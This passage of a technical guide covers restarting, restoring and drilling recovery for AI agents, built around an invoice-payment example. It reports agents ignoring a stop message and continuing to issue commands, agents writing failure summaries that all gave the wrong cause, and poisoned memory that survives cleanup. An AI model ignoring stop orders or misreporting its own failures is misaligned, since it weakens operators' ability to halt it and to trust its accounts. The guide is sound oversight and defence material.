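*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses a simple model to show the advantage of a clean start. If each clean attempt succeeds with probability *p₀*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p₀)^K*

If the agent keeps its failed attempts in view, later attempts succeed with a lower probability, *p₁*, and the chance falls to

*1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)*

With *p₀* = 0.761, *p₁* = 0.113 and three attempts, the chance of success is about 99% with clean starts and 81% without.

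This assumes that clean attempts fail independently, but an agent that misunderstands the task may fail the same way every time. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had made a puzzle unsolvable. Most restarted once they were told the puzzle was lost, but 34 of the 45 recovered runs then reached a new dead end. In another test, none of 126 retries solved the puzzle, whether or not the agent remembered its previous attempt. Agents also wrote 24 failure summaries, all of which gave the wrong cause, typically that a click hadn't registered. Results from hard puzzles may not apply to work such as processing invoices, but an operator should still have a person write down the cause of the failure instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

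A restart can also throw away a run that would have succeeded. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that an alarm's accuracy doesn't determine whether restarting helps. Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed, and an alarm correctly classifies 90% of both good and bad runs. Out of 100 runs, it flags 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If all 50 are restarted and every fresh attempt fails, the success rate falls from 50% to 45%. If 80% of the fresh attempts succeed, it rises to 85%.

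In one study's data from 194 attempts at 19 programming problems, none of 103 comparisons gave enough evidence to prefer restarting or continuing. The agents in that study were struggling with the problems rather than causing damage. Once an operator has taken an agent off a task, the useful comparison is between starting a fresh run and giving the work to people.

### Changing the agent

Replacing the model or its instructions makes sense if they caused the fault. The operator should keep an exact copy of the old version, because Wang and Qi found that asking software to write a reversal doesn't reliably restore the old behaviour. Three such reversals left 16% of tasks with different outcomes from the original, beyond normal variation.

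Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the invoice company replaces the supplier list, the model and the instructions together, it won't be able to tell which change led to a good or bad result.

### Why a correct checkpoint can be unsafe

A checkpoint may be undamaged and predate the fault, yet still be unsafe to resume from. *Safe to Resume?* gives the example of an agent that removes malicious code from a program, scans the cleaned version and records that it passed. If the operator then restores the old files but leaves the agent's memory unchanged, the agent may release the infected program as safe, because its memory still holds the genuine scan result for the cleaned version.

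The paper calls the property that this restore breaks *execution continuity*. The states, decisions, assumptions and effects that an agent carries across a restore must fit together as parts of one valid, uninterrupted run. The paper identifies five ways a restore can break it:

- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. The invoice agent might remember checking a supplier list, while its workspace now holds a different list.
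- **Inconsistent internal state.** The checkpoint has all the necessary parts, but they come from different times, such as a test result from after a repair and files from before it.
- **External state mismatch.** The agent's memory relies on an outside fact that has since changed. A supplier may have closed the bank account that the agent confirmed at 20:00.
- **Unbound replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result, but an earlier approval or check still applies. A manager might approve one batch of payments and the restored agent assemble another.
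- **Unrecorded external effects.** The agent has acted since the checkpoint, but its restored memory has no record of the action.

To measure how common these failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. They restored a random checkpoint from each execution using the system's own method and, where necessary, reran the steps that followed. The table gives the number of executions, out of 347 per system, in which each failure occurred.

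| System | Incomplete | Inconsistent | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

The results largely follow from how much each system saves. E2B saves the whole machine at one moment, so its internal state was always complete and consistent, but it can't restore outside systems or make the model repeat itself exactly. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different points, which explains their many inconsistent states. CrewAI's checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything outside, so its zero for external mismatch doesn't show that it is safer.

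The researchers counted a mismatch if the state involved could affect the task's outcome, even if nothing bad followed, so these figures measure hazards rather than accidents. An operator would also choose a checkpoint deliberately rather than at random. On the other hand, unrecorded effects occurred in only 2.3% of executions because few tasks made lasting changes to outside services. The invoice agent makes three external changes per invoice, so almost any restore would leave some unrecorded.

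Changing the order of the action and its record doesn't solve this. A separate test of 96 workflows caused a failure between an external action and the record that it was complete. When the action came first, 90 workflows failed on recovery, for example by paying twice. When the record came first, 93 failed, for example by skipping a payment that had never gone out. The journal therefore needs an entry both before and after each action.

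Vague wording in saved plans also causes problems. The researchers found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a restore, "use the current supplier list" could refer to a different list than it did when the plan was saved. Specifying the version, as in "use supplier list version 7", avoids this.

The restore function may not work as documented. According to *Safe to Resume?*, CrewAI's documentation describes resuming without repeating completed tasks. But *Resume Means Resume* (2026) says that CrewAI restores the saved state and then starts again from the first task. Operators should test how their installed version resumes, with external actions blocked during the test.

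### Repeated actions and revived approvals

*ACRFence* tested what happens when an agent is restored to a point just before an irreversible action it has already taken. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The tests used Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model, with simulated outside services.

The simulated bank checked for duplicates using a reference number that the agent made up. The restored agent made up a new number, so the bank treated the repeat as a new payment. Language models can word the same request differently each time, even at settings meant to prevent it. An idempotency key derived from the invoice number would have stayed the same. Ten trials with one model can't establish how often restored agents repeat actions elsewhere, but the researchers found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in all 12 agent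 frameworks they surveyed.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves an action once, and the agent uses that approval before being restored to an earlier state. The agent then holds the approval again and has no record of using it. If the server receiving the approval checks only that it is genuine, it may accept it for a different action. In the tests, this reuse succeeded in both attempts. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

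The proposed defence is the log of irreversible calls described earlier. It returns the recorded reply when the agent repeats a request, and blocks a changed request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. It also warns the agent about approvals already used.

The researchers haven't built or tested this defence, and the language model that compares requests could misjudge them. An exact rule, such as one payment per invoice number, is more dependable where a company can state one. Before any restart, the company should cancel all the old run's approvals and have people issue new ones.

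### When nobody has found the cause

Nuclear power has a strict precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, calls for procedures to ensure that staff fully understand the cause of an unscheduled shutdown before they restart a reactor. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *RC.RP-05*, similarly advises organisations to check that they have remedied the root causes of an incident before they put restored assets back into production.

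Operators can't always meet that standard, because a model's behaviour can be hard to explain even with complete records. Investigators should first try to reproduce the fault in a copy of the run with all external actions blocked. If they can't reproduce it, the safest choice is to leave the work with people. A reasonable alternative is to let the agent prepare drafts that people check one by one, because the operator doesn't have to trust the agent in that case.

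A few clean nights don't show that an unexplained fault is gone. If the fault appears on one night in 20, the company has a 77% chance of seeing five clean nights in a row even if it has fixed nothing. It would take 59 clean nights to bring that chance below 5%.

### A restart procedure

When the operator knows the cause and has removed it, the restart can go in this order:

1. **Clean the memory.** Remove notes, summaries and saved procedures that came from the fault.
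2. **Issue new credentials and approvals.** Give the agent only the access it needs for the remaining work, and make sure the old credentials no longer work.
3. **Recheck earlier findings.** Confirm any fact, check or approval from the old run that the new run will rely on.
4. **Try the known failures.** Run them with all external actions blocked.
5. **Run a small share.** Hold its effects until people have checked them.
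6. **Widen in stages.** Write down beforehand what result allows the next stage and what result ends the restart.

Cleaning the memory is probably the easiest step to get wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites research in which 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still worked after the original poisoned records were gone. Ordinary mistakes can spread too. In an experiment reported in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent wrote new records based on what it read in its own memory, and 99% of the records became false even though no attacker added anything after the start.

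Scanning memories for suspicious text won't find a plausible but wrong account number. *memorywire* (2026) tested ways of cleaning a poisoned memory, with a score that gave zero both for doing nothing and for deleting everything. Content scanning scored 0.036. Records of where each memory came from, and rollback, worked much better, though the developers of that system also wrote the test. *MemSecBench* (2026) points out that a repair can also fail by deleting good memories with the bad. The invoice company can tolerate that loss because the agent needs little from its notes to pay a bill.

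### Restarting the last 760 invoices

The invoice company knows that the corrupted supplier list caused the fault, so it can keep the same model and instructions. A fresh run is better than a restored one because the company needs almost nothing from the old run's memory. The company compares version 7 of the supplier list with the finance department's list, then gives version 7 to the new run. It also gives the run a new plan containing only invoices 441 to 1,200, except any that clerks have already paid or claimed.

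The finance manager's approval from 19:45 covered only the old run, so the manager approves each stage of the restart separately. The agent's new bank credential can only prepare payments to accounts on the finance department's list. The company first tests the agent on the 39 invoices it got wrong, with external actions blocked, and then proceeds as follows.

| Stage | Invoices | What clerks check before release | Condition for continuing |
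|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, chosen at random | All 60 | No wrong accounts and at most one other error |
| 2 | 200 | All 200 | No wrong accounts and at most three other errors |
| 3 | 500 | 60 at random, spread across the run | Stop at any wrong account or a second other error |

The conditions allow for a few errors because even a sound agent makes some. A sound agent that makes a minor mistake on 0.5% of invoices has a 96% chance of passing stage 1 and a 98% chance of passing stage 2. An agent with a 5% error rate has about a 19% chance of passing stage 1, but only about a 1% chance of passing stage 2. Stage 3 still needs checks throughout, because the original fault began partway through a run that had started well.

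The 320 checks take 10.7 clerk-hours at 30 an hour, compared with 63.3 clerk-hours to process all 760 invoices by hand. The agent needs a little over six hours of working time. If it fails a stage, the clerks process the remaining invoices by hand, so they should start on the most urgent ones before the trial begins.

### Who should sign off

Unlike a pause, a restart should require approval from more than one person. At the invoice company, someone who has examined the fault should confirm the cause, and the finance manager should accept the risk to the payments. It would also help to involve someone who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog, since the people under the most pressure to restart are poorly placed to judge the evidence.

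When the NRC reviewed nuclear plants' restart procedures, it looked for written restart criteria, the qualifications and authority of the people involved, and rules for when to require an independent review. It also expected plants to preserve the physical evidence needed for that review. An operator of AI agents could cover the same points on one page.

Software can approve some changes to an agent, but someone has to test the software first. Wang and Qi propose allowing a change without human approval only if the old version is still available and the operator has measured how reliable the automatic check is. A check can fail without reporting an error, as one did on their own platform. A language model was supposed to score training data partly on how balanced it was, but the version in use gave 0.250 in all 40 test runs, regardless of the balance. Operators can catch this kind of fault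 by giving the check something obviously bad and seeing whether the score changes. Wang and Qi's rule covers ordinary faults in agents, not deliberate misbehaviour, so a person should approve every restart after a pull.

### Pressure to restart early

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that investigating thoroughly can conflict with returning quickly to normal operations. It advises organisations to use set criteria to decide when to begin recovery. These criteria are easier to defend if they were written before the incident, when nobody was under pressure to clear a backlog.

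A rough calculation can show whether another day of investigation is worthwhile. If new invoices keep arriving, the backlog grows by 60 clerk-hours a day, which costs $2,400 at $40 an hour. A repeat of the first incident would send $39,000 to the wrong accounts. If another day would identify the cause, waiting is cheaper than restarting now if the chance of a repeat is above about 6%. Late fees and harm to unpaid suppliers would raise that threshold.

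The company can also stop the backlog from growing without fully trusting the agent. If the agent prepares all 1,200 new invoices as drafts and clerks check every one, the checking takes 40 clerk-hours a day, which is all that five clerks can provide. No payment leaves without a person's approval. But this leaves no time to cover illness or clear older work, and tired clerks may start approving drafts without reading them. The company should borrow a few more people and mix some invoices with known errors into the drafts to see whether the clerks still catch them.

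## Rehearsing recovery and measuring it

The invoice company's recovery depends on a bank that can hold its queue, saved copies that staff can read, and clerks who still work fast enough. If nobody has tried these before they are needed, the company should assume that some of them don't work. The *Data Integrity* chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering compares a broken recovery method to a light bulb that failed hours before anyone flicked the switch.

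### GitLab's five ways back

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair its standby database and deleted files from the main one by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a way to restore the data.

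| Way back | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup in cloud storage | Nothing there, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and failed every time |
| Standby database | Wiped earlier that night, during the repair |
| Daily disk snapshots | Never switched on for the database servers, because staff thought the other backups were enough |
| Daily copy for the test system | Almost 24 hours old |
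| Extra copy for the test system | Six hours old and usable |

The extra copy existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for an unrelated test. Copying it back took about 18 hours because the test system used slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The failed backups triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Google recommends an alarm that goes off when a report of *success* fails to arrive, which would also have exposed the email problem. GitLab found that restores went untested because nobody was responsible for testing them. One test would have revealed the empty storage. McDonald and Reilly (2017) even say, in *Creating better disaster recovery plans*, that a backup isn't really a backup until someone has restored it.

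### How Google rehearses

When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, Google had already simulated restoring such data from tape many times. Staff could therefore estimate how long the restore would take, and they recovered every account within several hours of that estimate. Google advises automating restore tests and running them continuously, because people do manual tests too rarely. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* judges such a test by whether the data is intact, how long the restore took and how much recent work is missing. At GitLab, the restore took 18 hours and six hours of work was missing.

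The easiest exercise to run needs no equipment. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes at which a leader presents a real or invented outage to two colleagues. They say what they would check or do, and the leader tells them what happens. In a quarterly exercise, the Google Search team asks everyone to predict how a search system will react to damage, then deliberately damages it bit by bit.

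Google also runs a company-wide disaster test called DiRT, which its engineers started in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. For several days a year, they break live systems and forbid key experts and leaders to help. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own account, describes problems that reading the plans would not have revealed. In the first test, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and staff discovered that the call could hold only 40. When a data centre needed diesel fuel, nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

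### Four drills for agents

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents and traces its use in live services to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that broke parts of the company's own systems. Four faults cover most of what an agent's operator needs to test.

**A drill should stop a live run at a random step.** Staff who choose the moment will tend to pick a tidy one, between invoices, but a random stop may come after the record update and before the payment. The drill should also check whether the stop is enforced or depends on the agent complying. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent a stop message to agents in the middle of a server check. Two older OpenAI models ignored it in all 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average, even when they acknowledged the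 message. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. When the harness ended the run instead, all 120 runs across six models stopped.

Passing one stop test isn't enough. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) applied a 30-item checklist to a harness he had built himself. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and he didn't test the other five. The harness failed the item on stopping overall, even though it passed that item's main test, which checks that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop. In another of Joshi's tests, which is worth copying, the tester stops the agent while it is waiting for an approval, then approves the request and checks that the harness refuses it.

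In a **dropped-acknowledgement drill**, the test service carries out a payment but withholds its reply, as in UndoBench. Staff should check for duplicate payments and whether anyone can establish what happened, because a system can pass the first check and fail the second. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), simple harnesses repeated the action 117 times in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, while a harness with a journal, idempotency keys and reconciliation never did. With reconciliation switched off, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened.

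Xu also had to run extra trials because the first ones lacked proof of whether a reply had been lost or only delayed. The drill therefore needs its own record that the fault occurred. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the run's trace. The model should not see this mark, or the agent may respond to the test instead of the fault.

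In one rehearsal, a compensation fails because the test bank refuses one of the cancellations. The others should continue, and a person should receive the refused one with enough detail to act on it. This test would expose a rollback that halts at the first error, as RAC's published algorithm does.

One drill is to withdraw the model for a day. Clerks do the work without the agent, and the person who knows the process best doesn't take part. Five clerks would process about 480 of the day's 1,200 invoices. The agent could clear the other 720 within six hours of its return, so the drill delays some payments but doesn't create a lasting backlog.

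### Seven measures

The times and counts should come from the bank, the database and the mail server, because the harness may report that it has stopped while its actions are still taking effect. The invoice figures below assume that the person on duty ordered the stop at 23:38, and that the bank later recovered 20 of the 27 payments it had released to wrong accounts.

| Measure | Definition | Invoice example |
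|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong action until someone who can stop the run is alerted | 2 hours |
| Time to full stop | From the alert until nothing the run started can still take effect | 28 minutes |
| Actions after the stop order | External actions the agent takes after someone orders it to stop | Up to 12, on 4 invoices |
| Share of effects accounted for | Effects whose present state the outside systems have confirmed, divided by all the run's effects | 779 of 780 (99.9%) |
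| Effects left unrepaired | Wrong effects that nobody has restored or offset | 7 of 117, worth about $7,000 |
| Time until people carry the load | From the agent's stop until people work at the rate the plan requires | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Legitimate work lost in the repair | Sound work that the repair destroys or delays | None destroyed; 68 correct payments held until as late as noon |

The agent stopped after 10 minutes, at 23:40, but the bank did not confirm that it was holding the queue until 23:58, so the time to full stop is 28 minutes. A company that timed only the agent would miss the last 18 minutes, which were riskier.

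The 99.9% overstates how well the recovery went. The missing effect is the payment for invoice 440, and the total of 780 comes from the journal, so a change the journal missed would not lower the score. A drill can test for this by having someone use the agent's account to make a few changes that the journal doesn't record, then counting how many the staff find.

The measures also have to be read together. Restoring all 39 supplier records from saved copies would have been the fastest repair, but it would have erased six colleagues' edits. If 1,200 new invoices arrived every day, five clerks could not keep up, however promptly they started.

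### What a clean record proves

The arithmetic for sampling invoices also applies to drills. If recovery fails 9.5% of the time, the chance of 30 successful drills in a row is 0.905^30, or 5%. So after 30 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost one in ten, at 95% confidence. When no drill has failed, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of drills. Getting that upper limit below 5% takes 59 successful drills in a row, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

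At one drill a quarter, 30 drills take seven and a half years. By then the company will have replaced the model, the harness and probably some of the staff, so the early results would be weak evidence about the current system. An automatic restore test that runs every night reaches 299 runs in ten months, but it tests only whether data can be restored. Full drills are too rare to establish a failure rate and are mainly useful for finding faults to fix.

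### A one-page drill plan

The invoice company could run this plan every quarter, with a role-played incident every month and a day without the model once a year.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the night staff stop a faulty run and hold its payments before the next bank release? |
| Setting | Copies of the supplier database and accounting system, the bank's test service, and a mail server that can't send outside the company |
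| Faults | From a randomly chosen invoice, 15% of bank details are wrong. The bank withholds one reply and refuses one cancellation. |
| People | The person on duty and one clerk respond. The finance manager can't be reached. A drill leader runs the faults and an observer keeps the times. |
| Warning | Staff know the week but not the night |
| End the drill if | Any request reaches a live system, a real incident begins, or the leader loses track of what is running |
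| Way back | Revoke the test credentials, delete the copies and the agent's notes from the drill, and search the live bank list for the drill's run number |
| Pass | Full stop within 20 minutes of the alert, no new action more than a minute after the order, every effect accounted for, no sound edit lost |
| Afterwards | Each fault gets an owner and a date, and staff repeat the failed part within a month |

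The example run would have failed this drill on three conditions: the full stop took 28 minutes, the agent was still acting more than a minute after the order, and the status of one payment remained unknown. These failures are a reason to keep the thresholds, because the company will learn little from a drill it already passes.

### Drilling on live systems

Rehearsing on copies is safer than rehearsing on live systems, but the results can mislead. *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that a test environment may be configured quite differently from the real one. For instance, the bank's test service might honour idempotency keys while its live service ignores them.

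Live drills such as Google's DiRT, however, have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google limits the harm by having experts from several teams review each test, requiring a plan to reverse the test, and staffing a command centre that can step in. It also excuses any service that its owners already know would fail, and counts it as having failed without causing an outage.

Rehearsing with an agent adds the risk of effects that nobody can undo, so the choice of where to rehearse should depend on the reversibility class of the actions involved. Stopping a sound invoice run leaves at most one invoice half finished, so the company can do it live once the stop has worked on a copy. Dropping a reply from the live bank could make the agent pay a supplier twice. The company can instead test this by sending $1 to its own second account twice with the same key. It can check the cancellation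 route with another $1 payment, preferably at 23:40, when the bank may have nobody on duty.

### What an assessor should ask

An auditor, insurer or customer may need to judge from outside whether an agent's operator can recover from a stop. A written recovery plan is weak evidence of this unless the operator has tested it, and few of the leaders in Faye's survey had tested one.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
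|---|---|
| When did you last stop a live run, and what happened after the order? | The time of the order, set against the outside systems' own logs |
| Have you restored data from every backup you rely on? | A dated result for each, with the time taken and the data missing |
| Can you account for everything this run did? | Staff reconstruct a past run that the assessor picks |
| What happens when a reply is lost or a compensation fails? | Drill results, with proof that the fault occurred |
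| Who may stop the agent, and who repairs its effects? | A rota with names, and a written agreement with any outside platform |
| How much of the work could people do tomorrow? | Timed results from a day without the model |
| What did your last drill break? | The repair, and a later drill that passed |

The question about repair matters because an operator and its platform provider may each expect the other to do the repairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that duty to whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the operator, the provider or both. If the operator answers "nothing" to the last question, the drills were probably too easy.

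### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these abilities for AI systems classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it.

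The article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't mention rehearsals. It is also unclear what counts as a safe state for an agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that this depends on which part of the system someone stopped and what they preserved, since pending actions can continue and completed changes remain. At 23:40 the invoice agent had halted, but 80 suspect payments were still due to go out at midnight. The time taken to stop completely and the share of effects accounted for would be reasonable evidence of a safe halt.

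The European Union postponed these rules in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Paying a company's own suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use.

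Technical standards could eventually define what a safe halt requires, and a system that meets them will be presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps updated, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published as of October 2026, and that one covers quality management.
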